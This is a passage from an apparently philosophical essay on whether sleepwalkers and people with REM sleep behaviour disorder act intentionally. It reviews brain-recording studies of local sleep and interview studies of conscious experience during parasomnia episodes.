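By the same reasoning, the man who hit his wife does have an excuse. He would not have swung his arm if he had known who was next to him, so he acted because of his ignorance. We could therefore accept that he acted intentionally and still not blame him for the blow. Sosa and Ichikawa's objection is much weaker against this use of the belief model than against the idea that people are guilty of adultery in their dreams.

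### Whether real movement changes the answer

Soteriou's second step still applies when a dreamer hits a real person, although it then seems much less natural to call the fight only imaginary than it does in an ordinary dream, where the sleeper lies still. If the man only imagined deciding to hit someone, the movement of his arm does not make the decision real. Someone who dozes on a train and imagines a fight may jerk an arm and hit the next passenger, but we would not say that they had thrown a punch.

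A woman in a virtual-reality headset might swing at a virtual boxer and hit a friend who has walked too close. She would have swung her arm intentionally but hit her friend by accident, much as Davidson's passenger boarded the wrong plane. The man in bed is like her if the belief model is right, but more like the passenger on the train if Soteriou's model is right.

Real movement does matter on functionalist theories, which hold that a state is an intention because of its causes and effects. Cowan notes that if only causes and effects inside the mind or nervous system count, dreamed intentions could be the same kind of state as waking ones. This is less clear if causes and effects in the outside world also count, because an ordinary dreamer's intentions do not move anything. RBD may restore part of the connection between intentions and the outside world. If the man's dreamed intention moves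 his arm towards where he dreams the burglar is, it does much of what a waking intention does.

The man's connection to his surroundings is still incomplete, because he cannot see the bedroom. The woman in the headset will stop when she hears her friend cry out, but he may go on fighting the burglar. Sleepers with RBD seem to move in a dreamed space and not in the room. Of the 675 movements in the video analysis, only four involved bending the trunk forwards or backwards, which a person would normally have to do to get out of bed. The man may be guiding his dreamed arm, as Frankfurt's account of action requires, but he can do little to correct his real arm when it goes somewhere else.

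Lucid dreamers provide the clearest evidence that people can act intentionally in REM sleep. The paralysis of REM sleep spares the eyes, so lucid dreamers can tell researchers that they know they are dreaming by moving their eyes in a pattern agreed beforehand. They really move their eyes, and they do it for a reason, following a plan they remember. Soteriou can accept this because he suggests that lucid dreamers regain a limited ability to direct their thoughts.

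But once Soteriou allows that this ability can return in part, he can less easily insist that it is completely absent from every other dream. He also suggests distinguishing states of consciousness by how far they reduce people's control over their thinking. The man in bed could have had enough control to decide to hit back without having enough to wonder how a burglar had got into the bed.

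## Which parts of the brain are awake during an episode

How much control a sleeper keeps may depend on which parts of the brain are awake. In disorders of arousal, some regions are awake while others still produce the slow waves of deep sleep, a state called local sleep. If the regions still asleep are those needed for planning and judgement, that would fit the middle position, on which the sleeper carries out a routine without supervising it. Most of the evidence suggests they are, but it comes from short episodes in small numbers of people.

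### How part of a brain can sleep

In deep sleep, individual neurons in the cortex alternate between activity and brief silence. Gibbs, Proserpio and colleagues (2015), in *Sleep-related epileptic behaviors and non-REM-related parasomnias*, describe experiments on cats in which these neurons were active most of the time, with regular silent gaps. When huge numbers of neurons fall silent and start up again together, electrodes on the scalp pick up a large, slow wave. In a waking brain the neurons are out of step, so their signals partly cancel and the recorded waves are small and fast. Researchers measure the slow pattern as delta power, the strength of waves at roughly 0.5 to 4 cycles per second, and the fast one as beta power, at roughly 18 to 30.

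One region can keep up the slow rhythm while another does not. The best human evidence comes from people with severe epilepsy, whose surgeons sometimes place electrodes inside their brains to find where the seizures start. Gibbs and colleagues review such recordings, in which slow waves often appeared in one area and not in others. In one recording from NREM sleep, the motor cortex showed fast activity for tens of seconds while part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, kept producing slow waves. Something similar can happen in a waking brain. According to Scientific American's *Are Sleepwalking Killers Conscious?*, small groups of neurons briefly stop firing in awake, sleep-deprived rats, and they do so more often the longer the rats have gone without sleep.

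A partial awakening is therefore not a sign of illness in itself. It may even be useful, because it lets people turn over or pull up a blanket without fully waking. *The Awakening Brain is Characterized by a Widespread and Spatiotemporally Heterogeneous Increase* cites research suggesting that people can take up to 30 minutes to return to their normal waking state. On the usual account of sleepwalking, something rouses a person from deep sleep, but the arousal stops before it reaches the whole brain.

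### Blood flow and electrodes inside the brain

*SPECT during sleepwalking* (Bassetti et al., 2000) reported the first imaging of this mixture during an episode. The patient was a 16-year-old who sleepwalked once or twice a night. In the laboratory, he rose from bed with his eyes open and a scared expression, and researchers injected a weakly radioactive tracer 24 seconds after the episode began. The tracer lodges in the brain in proportion to blood flow, so a scan several hours later still showed the pattern of blood flow during the episode.

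According to *Neuroimaging of sleepwalking* (2013), blood flow during the episode was more than 25% higher than in deep sleep in the posterior cingulate cortex, on the midline towards the back of the brain, and in the front part of the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. Compared with healthy people who were awake, the boy had less activity in regions involved in attention, planning and judgement.

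Bassetti and colleagues described sleepwalking as "a dissociation between body sleep and mind sleep". That goes further than one scan of one patient can support. It also assumes that the regions that woke up serve only the body, although other researchers link one of them, the posterior cingulate cortex, to thinking about oneself and to experience in dreams.

Electrodes inside the brain measure electrical activity directly, but only where surgeons place them. *Evidence of dissociated arousal states during nrem parasomnia* (Terzaghi, Sartori and colleagues, 2009) reports one confusional arousal, recorded by chance in a 20-year-old man with epilepsy, who sat up and spoke briefly. His motor and cingulate cortex woke up, while slow waves increased in his frontal and parietal association areas, which combine information from other parts of the brain. This pattern began before he moved and lasted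 throughout the episode.

A later report on one patient, Terzaghi, Sartori and colleagues' *Dissociated local arousal states underlying essential clinical features* (2012), again found the frontal association areas asleep, along with the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories. The motor and cingulate cortex were awake, as was the amygdala, which is involved in fear. This would explain why sleepers often look frightened and remember little afterwards. But if the hippocampus was asleep, we can't infer from the patient's forgetting whether he or she experienced anything at the time.

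Recordings of more episodes showed a more complicated pattern. In *Confusional arousals during non-rapid eye movement sleep*, Flamand and colleagues (2018) analysed 19 confusional arousals in five people with epilepsy, leaving out any part of the cortex that was damaged or produced seizures. Activity changed in almost every area they studied. Slow waves increased in the last few seconds before the patients moved, mostly in the frontal lobes. As the patients roused, activity at every frequency increased in the frontal lobes and several other regions. Strong slow waves then spread through a wide network of frontal and parietal areas, while fast activity increased in the areas for movement and touch and in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobes just above the eyes. Flamand and colleagues think the slow waves in this network might explain the patients' altered consciousness. Their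 results do not fit a simple division into motor areas that are awake and frontal areas that are asleep.

*Violent and Complex Behaviors and Non-Restorative Sleep*, a review of these disorders in adults, adds that such recordings differ between patients and even between episodes in the same patient. Fast and slow rhythms can also occur together in the same region, so a region can be in states other than "asleep" and "awake".

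All the patients with electrodes inside their brains had epilepsy, which might have affected the results but probably does not explain the frontal slow waves. *A high-density polysomnographic picture of disorders of arousal* (Ratti, Amato and colleagues, 2018) reports frontal slow waves in a 22-year-old man without epilepsy, whose brain activity was recorded with scalp electrodes during 14 episodes over two nights. In the second night's episodes, recorded with 256 electrodes, slow waves began to increase in his right prefrontal cortex about 30 seconds before he moved. During the episodes, the slow waves spread across both sides of the prefrontal cortex and into the left temporal lobe.

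### A comparison with ordinary movements

Everyone's brain activity changes when they move in their sleep, so researchers also need to know how an episode differs from turning over. Amacker, Veneruso and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Shared local brain dynamics in pediatric and adult non-rapid eye movement parasomnias*, recording 19 children and 22 adults with disorders of arousal using 256 scalp electrodes. With so many electrodes, a computer model can estimate which part of the cortex each signal comes from. The final analysis covered 17 of the children and 20 of the adults, because the others turned out to have sleep apnoea or signs of epilepsy.

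Three sleep specialists watched the videos separately and classified each movement in deep sleep. They agreed on 84 episodes, 50 in children and 34 in adults, and on 146 ordinary movements, such as scratching or rearranging the bedclothes. They excluded another 81 movements because they could not agree about them. Amacker and colleagues then examined brain activity from five seconds before each movement to 15 seconds after it began, and compared the episodes with steady deep sleep two to three minutes earlier. Children and adults went through much the same sequence:

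- In the last five seconds before the movement, delta and beta power both rose over wide areas of the cortex.
- Once the movement had begun, delta power stayed high towards the front of the brain. The regions included the frontal pole, the orbitofrontal cortex, the inner surface of the prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex, which lies on the midline in front of the posterior cingulate.
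- Delta power fell below its deep-sleep level in the regions that control movement and sense the body's position. It also fell in the posterior cingulate cortex and in the precuneus, another midline region towards the back. The fall began within five seconds in adults and slightly later in children.
- Beta power stayed high on both sides of the brain throughout, including in the frontal regions that still had strong slow waves.

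In adults, delta power in the posterior midline and most of the movement areas did not differ significantly between episodes and ordinary movements during sleep. A partly awake motor cortex is therefore not specific to episodes, since it also occurs when sleepers make ordinary movements such as scratching their noses. Episodes differed in the frontal regions, where strong slow waves persisted in both age groups.

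Episodes also had more beta power than ordinary movements in many of the same frontal regions. This difference was clear in children, but in adults it appeared mainly towards the end of the 15 seconds. The frontal regions were therefore more awake during an episode than during an ordinary movement when measured by beta power, but more deeply asleep by the other measure. Amacker and colleagues describe these regions as being in a "sleep-like or mixed state".

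The beta power findings are less certain, because head muscles also produce fast electrical signals, and people use those muscles when they sit up and look around. Valomon, De Cuntis and colleagues (2026), in *High-density EEG signature of NREM sleep parasomnia episodes*, found a similar frontal mixture in 79 episodes from 20 people and warn that muscle activity may have affected it. But Flamand and colleagues also found fast activity in the orbitofrontal cortex using electrodes inside the brain, where muscles interfere much less, so some of the frontal beta activity is probably real.

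Amacker and colleagues conclude that arousal starts normally in these disorders but fails to spread across the cortex in a coordinated way. They suggest the cause may be in the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem nucleus that helps wake the cortex by releasing noradrenaline. It might activate the motor cortex but activate the prefrontal cortex too little. They did not measure activity in the locus coeruleus and present this as a hypothesis to test.

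### Conflicting findings

Not all other studies agree with this account. Biresaw, Vitrai and colleagues (2025), in *Brain localization and morphological changes in NREM parasomnias*, reviewed 18 studies from 2015 to 2024, covering 487 patients and healthy people, and called the results "highly inconsistent". Some researchers studied only sleepwalkers, while others included people with several disorders. They used different methods, and some measured brain activity before episodes, some during them and some on nights without episodes. The studies varied too much for the reviewers to combine the results statistically.

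Biresaw and colleagues still concluded that during an episode, the anterior cingulate and nearby frontal regions show waking activity while the rest of the brain sleeps. This is almost the opposite of what Amacker and colleagues say about the anterior cingulate. Part of the support for Biresaw's conclusion is mistaken. The review's introduction places the increased blood flow in Bassetti's patient in the anterior cingulate, but it was in the posterior cingulate, as the review says later. Januszko and colleagues (2016) provide better support. They found that beta activity increased in the anterior cingulate of sleepwalkers during the last four seconds before an episode.

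Both sides could be right about what they measured. Amacker and colleagues found that delta and beta power both increased in the anterior cingulate. Researchers would have called the region awake if they had looked only at beta power, and asleep if they had looked only at delta power. Some of the conflict is therefore about which measure to use when judging whether a region is awake.

A more serious conflict is over whether frontal slow waves persist at all. Cataldi and colleagues (2022) found that delta power fell across the whole cortex during adults' episodes. Amacker and colleagues attribute the difference to methods. They used only nights without any special procedure, removed interference from the recordings more cautiously and estimated where in the cortex the signals came from. These explanations are reasonable, but nobody has yet shown that they account for the difference.

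### From slow waves to missing abilities

Suppose that Amacker and colleagues are right about the frontal regions. A defender of the middle position could then argue as follows:

1. During an episode, several frontal regions show the slow waves of deep sleep.
2. A region that shows these slow waves cannot do the work it does in waking life.
3. In waking life, people need these regions in order to check what they are doing against their aims and values.
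4. Therefore, sleepers cannot check what they are doing in this way.

This fits Levy's theory that a practised skill can run without information about it reaching the systems for planning and evaluation. Gibbs and colleagues report that brain regions communicate less effectively in NREM sleep, which is roughly what the theory requires. Frontal regions dominated by slow waves might receive little information about what the motor regions are doing, or be unable to use it.

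The second step is too strong as it stands. Even in deep sleep, neurons are active most of the time, and the frontal regions also showed fast activity during these episodes. The rats whose neurons briefly stopped firing were still awake. Slow waves probably make a region work less well, but the recordings don't show how much less, so the person may have poor judgement rather than none.

The review also reports that Desjardins and colleagues (2018) scanned ten sleepwalkers and found lower blood flow in parts of their frontal lobes than in other people's, both in deep sleep and while awake and resting. Nobody concludes from this that sleepwalkers cannot act intentionally during the day, so it is risky to infer too much from low frontal activity during an episode. The reduction may be much larger during an episode, but then the argument against intentional action depends on how large it is and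 on what people can still do at that level.

The third step relies on research about what each region does when people are awake. Amacker and colleagues list "executive control" beside one frontal region and "reward" beside another, but they did not test how well the sleepers could control themselves or judge what was worth doing. Most regions of the cortex also contribute to more than one ability. To show that an ability is missing, researchers need to test the ability itself, ideally while recording the brain.

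The questions the technicians asked in this study could not serve as such a test. If an episode lasted more than 20 to 30 seconds, they called the patient's name and asked things like "Where are we?" Two correct answers in a row counted as the end of the episode. This is a reasonable way to decide when someone has woken up, but it means the study could not have found a sleepwalker who could hold a sensible conversation.

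People who think that sleepwalkers perform real actions can accept all of these findings, since they already agree that sleepwalkers' judgement is impaired. They can also point out that the regions that partly woke include the supplementary motor area, which is involved in planning and starting movements, and the superior parietal lobule, which helps people work out where things are. Someone looking for a fox in a wardrobe would need both. But both would also be useful for running a script, and delta power in a region could be the same whether the behaviour is guided by the sleeper's own beliefs or only by low-level motor representations.

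Defenders of the restrictive position can draw on the comparison with the anarchic hand. Frontal slow waves may briefly affect the whole body in the way that damage to the frontal lobes can affect one hand. The comparison is suggestive, but slow waves are not damage, and the supplementary motor area, which is in the frontal lobes, was among the regions that partly woke. The recordings also give little support to the premise that sleepwalkers are unconscious. Amacker and colleagues note that the posterior regions that woke are very similar to those that Cataldi and colleagues (2024) linked to conscious experience during episodes.

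These recordings come from NREM sleep, so they are not evidence about whether people act on dreams in REM sleep behaviour disorder. In 12% of the children's episodes, the child interacted with something imaginary, for example by holding a conversation or pointing at something that was not there. None of the adults did this. Such behaviour is consistent with acting on a dream, but the brain recordings cannot show what the children thought they were seeing or whom they thought they were talking to.

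### Short episodes in bed

Almost everyone in these studies stayed in bed. In Amacker and colleagues' 84 episodes, people mostly opened their eyes, sat up, stared and looked around, and only one child tried to sleepwalk. The man in Ratti and colleagues' report did little more than raise his head, look around and mumble. His episodes lasted 70 seconds on average. Bassetti's patient got out of bed, but the scan shows his brain at only one point, soon after the episode began. None of these studies recorded a sleeper driving a car or attacking someone.

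This is partly because of the methods. A sleeper wearing 256 electrodes cannot wander far, and large movements spoil the signal. Complex episodes are also uncommon in laboratories. Baldini and colleagues, whose patients seldom walked on camera, suggest that people forget most of their minor episodes, so laboratory recordings include many that would otherwise go unreported.

Parks's drive must have taken about a quarter of an hour even on a clear road. Amacker and colleagues' analysis stops 15 seconds after the first movement, when delta power in the posterior regions was still falling in adults. Nobody knows whether the frontal regions stay as they are over the next ten minutes or gradually wake up too. If Parks's frontal lobes had largely woken by the time he reached the motorway, we could learn very little from these findings about most of his drive.

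Longer and more complicated behaviour might also need more of the brain to be awake from the start. Valomon and colleagues found less slow-wave activity in more complex episodes, but they had recorded too few episodes for the difference to be statistically significant. Even their complex episodes consisted of behaviour such as purposeful movements and talking, which is much simpler than following a route through traffic.

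Frontal slow waves would not explain why Parks attacked his parents-in-law either, even if his brain was producing them. Scientific American argues that low activity in the frontal lobes cannot fully account for violence during sleep, because many children sleepwalk without hurting anyone. The slow waves that Amacker and colleagues recorded came mostly from people who only sat up and looked confused.

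## Whether sleepwalkers are unconscious or only forget

Parks could not remember his drive, and he took this to mean he had not known about it at the time. The argument that sleepwalkers are unconscious and therefore do not act often relies on the same inference, that someone who remembers nothing of an episode experienced nothing during it.

The inference fails if people have experiences during an episode and then lose them. There are three cases to keep apart:

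- The sleeper experienced nothing.
- The sleeper experienced something but can't say what. Dream researchers call this a "white dream". It is like waking up certain that you were dreaming but unable to recall any of the dream.
- The sleeper experienced something and can describe it.

Wong, Herzog and colleagues (2025), in *A dream EEG and mentation database*, sort people's reports into these three groups. They define "no experience" as recalling nothing and having no impression that there was anything to recall. But someone who had an experience and completely forgot it would report the same thing. An interview can therefore give fairly good evidence that a sleeper experienced something, but only weak evidence that they experienced nothing.

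### How sleepwalkers came to seem unconscious

Cataldi, Stephan and colleagues (2024), in *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams*, trace reports of dreamlike experiences during sleepwalking back to the eighteenth century. The discovery of REM sleep in the early 1950s made such reports look doubtful. Stucky (2025), in *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!*, describes a large early study in which people reported dreams after 80% of awakenings from REM sleep but only 7% from NREM sleep. In the 1960s, researchers made the first brain recordings of sleepwalking and found that it began in deep NREM sleep. Since they thought such sleep was largely dreamless, they came to regard sleepwalking as a mostly unconscious "ambulatory automatism".

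This reasoning lost its main support as evidence of dreaming in NREM sleep accumulated. Earlier studies had missed it partly because they asked people what they had been dreaming. When David Foulkes asked what had been going through their minds, people reported some experience after up to 70% of NREM awakenings. Across 69 studies of healthy sleepers since 2000, Stucky found that people could describe an experience after about 60% of awakenings from NREM sleep and 83% from REM sleep. Even for the deepest stage of NREM sleep, the figure was 51%.

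Early evidence also came from parasomnias themselves. In 1974, Fisher and colleagues questioned patients immediately after sleep terrors. The patients described a vivid experience in 58% of cases and vaguely remembered one in another 7%. The official diagnostic criteria nevertheless still reflect the older view. As *The Prevalence of Sexsomnia in a General Population Sample* summarises them, the criteria include little or no thought or dream imagery and partial or complete amnesia for the episode.

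### What patients remember over a lifetime

Most later researchers asked patients whether they had ever experienced anything during an episode. In the larger studies that Cataldi and colleagues cite, between 66% and 94% of adults could describe at least one such experience, compared with about a third of children. In one French study, 71% of the patients interviewed remembered something, nearly always a single visual scene. Most of the scenes were frightening, and in those that involved aggression, the dreamer was always the victim.

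Baldini and colleagues found that 35 of their 45 adult patients could sometimes recall what had been in their minds during an episode. Twenty-nine of them recalled something distressing, such as a truck running them over, mice infesting the house or walls crashing down in an earthquake. The other six described only quiet experiences, such as reliving the day. One of the frightening scenes was a fox in the room, so the patient who searched the wardrobe for a fox probably remembered the fox afterwards.

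Some patients describe much stranger beliefs. Longe, Omodan and colleagues (2022), in *Non-REM parasomnias*, reviewed 16 studies of such experiences in adults. One patient was looking for a safe place to put some lettuce. Another pulled down the curtains while dreaming that creatures were staring at her. Three people with confusional arousals were convinced during episodes that they were dead, dying or out of their bodies. One of them worried about getting back in and pinched themselves to check that their body was alive.

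Lifetime recall figures show that sleepwalkers are not always unconscious, but they give little indication of how often sleepwalkers are conscious. A patient who has sleepwalked every week for 20 years and remembers only one experience, such as a ceiling collapsing, counts as having recall. *Mental Activity During Episodes of Sleepwalking, Night Terrors or Confusional Arousals* (2021) gives a little more detail on frequency. Of the 25 adults in the study, 16 recalled at least one experience, and half of those 16 thought they had experienced something specific in around half of their episodes or more.

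Fourteen of the 20 children in the same study recalled nothing. Children may experience less during episodes, or they may only remember less or find their experiences harder to describe. Some of the children in Amacker and colleagues' recordings seemed to interact with imaginary things, so it is risky to treat a child's lack of recall as a lack of experience.

Memory is also a problem for adults, who may be describing an episode from years ago that their families have retold many times. Only three of the 16 studies in Longe and colleagues' review collected reports straight after an episode.

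### Interviews straight after an episode

Cataldi and colleagues questioned 22 adults with disorders of arousal after episodes in the laboratory. Each patient slept there twice while wearing 256 electrodes, once at night and once in the daytime after 25 hours without sleep. During the daytime session, the researchers also played increasingly loud tones once the patient was in deep sleep, since tones and lost sleep both make episodes more likely. When an episode ended, an examiner called the patient's name over an intercom and asked what they had experienced just before the call. Patients who described nothing had to say whether they had experienced something they could no longer remember or had experienced nothing.

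Three experts watched the videos separately and agreed that 75 of 102 possible episodes were genuine. These episodes came from 18 patients, and 27 of the episodes followed a tone. Most were short confusional arousals, and half of the episodes lasted 22 seconds or less. Nobody left the bed, although the electrode cable was long enough for patients to walk around the room. Patients were interviewed after 57 episodes. There was no interview after the others because the examiner did not recognise the episode in time or the patient went back to sleep too quickly.

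Patients described an experience after 32 of the 57 episodes (56%). After another 14 (25%), they said they had experienced something but couldn't say what, and after the remaining 11 (19%), they reported no experience. Patients therefore reported having been conscious in about four out of five episodes. Answers also differed between episodes in the same person, so we cannot divide sleepwalkers into those who are conscious during episodes and those who are not.

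Most of the experiences patients described were scenes in which something was happening, often something dangerous. One patient had to save ladybirds from dying, and another had to find a baby daughter who had fallen off the bed. Others thought a piece of furniture was coming down from the ceiling. Some scenes were calmer, such as needing to get to an appointment with a therapist or telling the examiner how to fall asleep without making noise. Five reports described only isolated images, such as cookies or green pastures, and two described thoughts, such as those about taxes and bills.

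The experts also compared patients' reports with their behaviour on video. The two clearly matched for 15 of the 32 experiences (47%) and partly matched for another four. Eleven had no apparent match, and for two the report was incompatible with the behaviour. Episodes with a clear match lasted 37 seconds on average, about twice as long as those after which patients reported nothing.

Patients who reported no experience did not look obviously unconscious. In 10 of these 11 episodes, they showed some sign of surprise, such as a sudden start or a puzzled look around. They talked in nine of the episodes and looked frightened in four. One man said that he had only turned over in bed, but he had sat up looking frightened. Either he experienced nothing and was guessing that he had turned over, or he dimly noticed himself moving and had already forgotten most of it by the time the examiner spoke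 to him.

Only two of the 18 experiences that patients described after a tone included anything like the sound, but danger was a common theme. Cataldi and colleagues suggest that a sudden arousal feels like an alarm, and that a sleeper who is already conscious and dreaming makes up a scene to fit it. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine's *study shows that adults have dreamlike thoughts during sleepwalking and sleep terrors* reports that the French researchers considered two possibilities. The scene may be the last part of a longer dream that the sleeper has otherwise forgotten, or the sleeper may create it just before or during the arousal. If the arousal comes first, the scene cannot explain why the sleeper started to move, but it could still explain what the sleeper did next.

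### A second set of interviews

Valomon and colleagues used a similar procedure for their 79 episodes, but their text and their table of individual episodes disagree on some counts. The text gives 28 simple confusional arousals, 26 complex ones and 28 episodes of sleeptalking, which add up to 82. The table lists 25 simple ones, which brings the total to 79. The text also attributes six episodes to REM sleep, whereas the table assigns all 79 to NREM sleep. The figures below follow the table, leaving out nine episodes for which it gives no report.

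| What the person reported | Cataldi and colleagues (57 episodes) | Valomon and colleagues (70 episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| An experience they could describe | 32 (56%) | 32 (46%) |
| An experience whose content they had lost | 14 (25%) | 4 (6%) |
| No experience | 11 (19%) | 34 (49%) |

The studies are fairly close on how often people could describe an experience from an episode, although one puts the rate of consciousness during episodes at 81% and the other at 51%. Most of the difference is in how the remaining reports divide between experiences whose content was lost and no experience at all, which is probably the hardest distinction for people who are half awake to make. The two groups also differed, since many of Valomon and colleagues' episodes consisted only of sleeptalking.

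People reported an experience after 14 of 23 complex confusional arousals (61%) but only 7 of 21 simple ones (33%). In a complex arousal, the person made purposeful or large movements with their eyes open, whereas in a simple one they might only look around. With so few episodes, this difference could be due to chance, but it fits the other study's finding that episodes lasted longer when the report clearly matched the behaviour. It also gives some reason to expect experience during more elaborate behaviour.

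The reports were less frightening than those in the other study, and only three involved clearly negative emotions. Eleven were about the laboratory. Several participants said a number aloud in their sleep and then explained that they had been answering one of the researchers' rating questions. One woman stretched, checked her phone and asked whether everyone was okay. She said she had been dreaming of something about to fall on people, and when the researchers asked about her emotions, she remembered that it was a brick wall.

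In 15 of the 36 episodes with an experience, participants said they had been aware of their own behaviour. One man sat up on his elbow, tapped his leg and said "Wow". Afterwards he explained that he had said it because somebody had wanted money from him and he didn't have it.

Behaviour is a poor guide to whether someone will report an experience. One man moved his arm as if cleaning something off the sheet, and said he had thought there were crumbs and a spider on the bed. In another episode he moved his arm the same way under the blanket, but reported no experience. Either he made the second movement unconsciously, or he had an experience and forgot it.

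### How much people forget

Some of Valomon and colleagues' participants changed their answers during the interview. A man who had pushed something away, given a thumbs-up and laughed first reported no experience, then began to remember something he could not describe clearly. Another at first recalled nothing, but later said he was supposed to be doing something and had fallen asleep. If the researchers had accepted the first answers, they would have counted both men as unconscious.

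Stucky found broader evidence of forgetting in healthy sleepers. People described an experience more often when researchers woke them by calling their name than when they used an alarm or another sound. The effect appeared only in NREM sleep, where the difference was around 20 percentage points. The method of waking can't change what someone experienced beforehand, so Stucky concludes that many people who report nothing have forgotten. The studies also differed in other ways, so an experiment that compared methods of waking in the same people would be more convincing. But the explanation is plausible, because an alarm distracts people just when they need to hold on to a fading memory.

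Healthy people lose the content of their experiences about as often as Cataldi and colleagues' patients did. In Stucky's review, people woken from NREM sleep reported an experience without content 24% of the time, compared with 25% for the patients. Forgetting on this scale is therefore normal after NREM sleep, and we don't need a special feature of sleepwalking to explain it.

### Whether people make up their experiences

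The opposite worry is that people invent an experience after they wake up. The philosopher Norman Malcolm argued in the 1950s that it makes no sense to say that someone who is sound asleep is experiencing anything. In his view, our whole concept of dreaming comes from the stories people tell when they wake. But Malcolm also thought that anyone who talks or walks about is not sound asleep, so his argument is not much of an objection to experience during sleepwalking.

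Daniel Dennett suggested a more threatening version, in which the brain might insert a ready-made memory at waking, like a cassette, so that people seem to remember a dream they never had. In *What I make up when I wake up*, Rosen (2013) rejects this as a general account, mainly because lucid dreamers can signal with their eyes that they are dreaming. But Rosen thinks people often fabricate much of what they report, because their memories are poor and dreams are strange enough to need tidying up. As evidence, Rosen points out that what people do and say in their sleep often does not match the dream they describe.

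Fabrication could also explain some of the matches. Someone who finds himself sitting up with a pounding heart may unknowingly invent a threat to explain it, as people invent reasons for choosing a police chief. Cataldi and colleagues' experts could see both the behaviour and the report when they judged whether the two matched, so they may have been too generous. A better test would give judges a set of videos and a set of reports and ask them to match each report to its video.

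Speech is harder to explain in this way. The woman asked whether everyone was okay before she woke and reported the brick wall, so at least the idea that people might be in trouble was already affecting what she did. In an older case, a man talked in his sleep about paying to see films of past experiences and then reported a similar dream. Rosen raises doubts about that case, partly because the researchers had hypnotised the man beforehand, but nobody had hypnotised the woman. A sceptic can still reply that an unconscious process produced her question and that the experience came later. Some patients classified as being in a vegetative state show different brain responses to sensible sentences and to sentences with the wrong ending, so processing language does not by itself prove that someone is conscious.

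Windt (2013) argues in *Reporting dream experience* that we should trust dream reports by default when researchers collect them promptly and under good conditions, because the best explanation for such reports is that people had the experiences they describe. This seems right for most of the reports in these two studies, even if people got some details wrong. Windt extends the same trust to people who say that they did not dream. If we accept that, some episodes really are unconscious.

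It is reasonable to believe most sleepwalkers who later describe an experience, since they would otherwise have had to invent it. Reports of no experience are less certain, because the person may have had one and forgotten it, as people do every morning. Sleepwalkers may still sometimes be unconscious, and nobody has a good way to find out how many of the reports of no experience are correct.

### Whether brain recordings can settle it

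If researchers could tell from brain activity whether a sleeping person was having an experience, they would not have to rely on memory. Cataldi and colleagues looked for such a sign in the 20 seconds before patients moved. Patients who later reported an experience had weaker slow waves and more fast activity towards the back of the brain, including its visual areas, than those who reported none. The same team had earlier found much the same pattern before healthy people reported dreams.

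Patients who reported an experience but could not recall its content differed from those who reported no experience in a very similar way, although the statistical evidence was weaker. Compared with patients who could not recall the content, those who could had more waking-like activity before they moved in a different area, which includes the right hippocampus, a memory region. Once they had started to move, they also had weaker slow waves across parts of the frontal and parietal lobes. We would expect this if experience and memory depend on partly different regions, so that a sleeper can have one without the other. The comparison rests on few episodes, though, and the paper gives the number with lost content as 14 in one place and 17 in another.

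Frontal slow waves were also larger and steeper before episodes with an experience than before episodes without one. So even if the strong frontal slow waves found during episodes impair judgement, they are not a sign that the sleeper is unconscious.

In *The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet*, Ruby (2020) criticises the method behind this research. The team's earlier work compared sleep before a dream report with sleep before a report of no dream, but the second group must include sleep in which people dreamed and then forgot. Ruby argues that this comparison can at best identify activity that predicts remembering a dream. Ruby also notes that 14 earlier studies using this approach gave inconsistent results, and that a later team who analysed recordings without knowing what the sleepers had reported found no reliable marker.

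Cataldi and colleagues can partly answer the first criticism, because the pattern at the back of the brain also appeared in patients who remembered having an experience but not its content. But if a patient had forgotten even having an experience, the episode would be counted among the 11 with "no experience", and the whole comparison was based on those episodes.

Researchers are still far from being able to tell from a recording whether a sleepwalker is conscious, though more recent results leave some hope for a marker. Wong and colleagues collected 2,643 awakenings from 20 datasets and used recordings from some of them to train a program to tell experience from no experience. Given two awakenings from NREM sleep, one with an experience and one without, the program would pick the right one about 59% of the time on its best average score, compared with 50% for guessing. For REM sleep the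 figure was 70%. The program used only three electrodes, and a fuller recording might give better results.

### Experiencing a scene and knowing what one is doing

The argument that sleepwalkers are unconscious and therefore do not act assumes that sleepwalkers in general are unconscious, which is very probably false. Defenders could limit the argument to episodes without experience. They would then have to say that the man with the spider acted when he first brushed at the sheet but perhaps not when he made the same movement again. That position is consistent, but we could rarely use it to decide whether a particular sleepwalker acted, because neither the person's memory nor a brain recording would settle whether the episode involved experience.

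Parks's amnesia is very weak evidence that he was unconscious on the motorway. Cataldi and colleagues questioned their patients as soon as an episode ended, and a quarter of the reports were already of an experience with no content. Nobody could question Parks until he had woken up at the scene of a killing and driven away from it. We also have no direct evidence that he was conscious. Cataldi and colleagues' interviews suggest that longer and more complex episodes are more likely to involve experience, but every episode they studied lasted less than two minutes.

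Conscious experience helps sleepwalkers meet Hart's condition for action, that a movement be part of something the person takes himself to be doing. If a patient searches the bedclothes because she believes her baby is trapped in them, her hands are moving as part of what she takes to be a search. The man who said "Wow" could even answer Anscombe's question "Why?", although he answered after waking and may have invented the answer.

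But someone can experience a scene vividly and still be badly wrong about what they are doing. In the 2021 study of children and adults, eight patients described seeing dreamed objects or people in their real homes, without questioning whether they were real. One of Valomon and colleagues' participants thought he could see, on the back wall of the room, the shadow of a golfer with a bag. These people seem to have seen the room and a dream at the same time. That would explain how a sleepwalker can find the real stairs while running from a dreamed fire.

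The awareness that participants reported in 15 episodes is also limited. A man who yells and throws his pillow at an imagined child in a rocking chair may know that he is yelling and throwing a pillow, but he does not know that there is no child. Levy's argument for excusing sleepwalkers concerns facts like the child's absence, which make behaviour right or wrong, so it can still hold even though sleepwalkers often have experiences. If Parks saw a dangerous stranger where Barbara Woods was standing, he was conscious and may have known he was fighting someone, but he did not know he was killing his mother-in-law.

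## How flexibly sleepwalkers respond to their surroundings

People who are wrong about what they are doing can often find out and stop. A man who picks up a stranger's suitcase by mistake at an airport will put it down when he reads the label. If Parks took Barbara Woods for a dangerous stranger, it matters whether anything she said or did could have corrected him. Philosophers use the term "reasons-responsiveness" for the ability to recognise reasons for and against what one is doing and to change what one does because of them.

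### Recognising reasons and reacting to them

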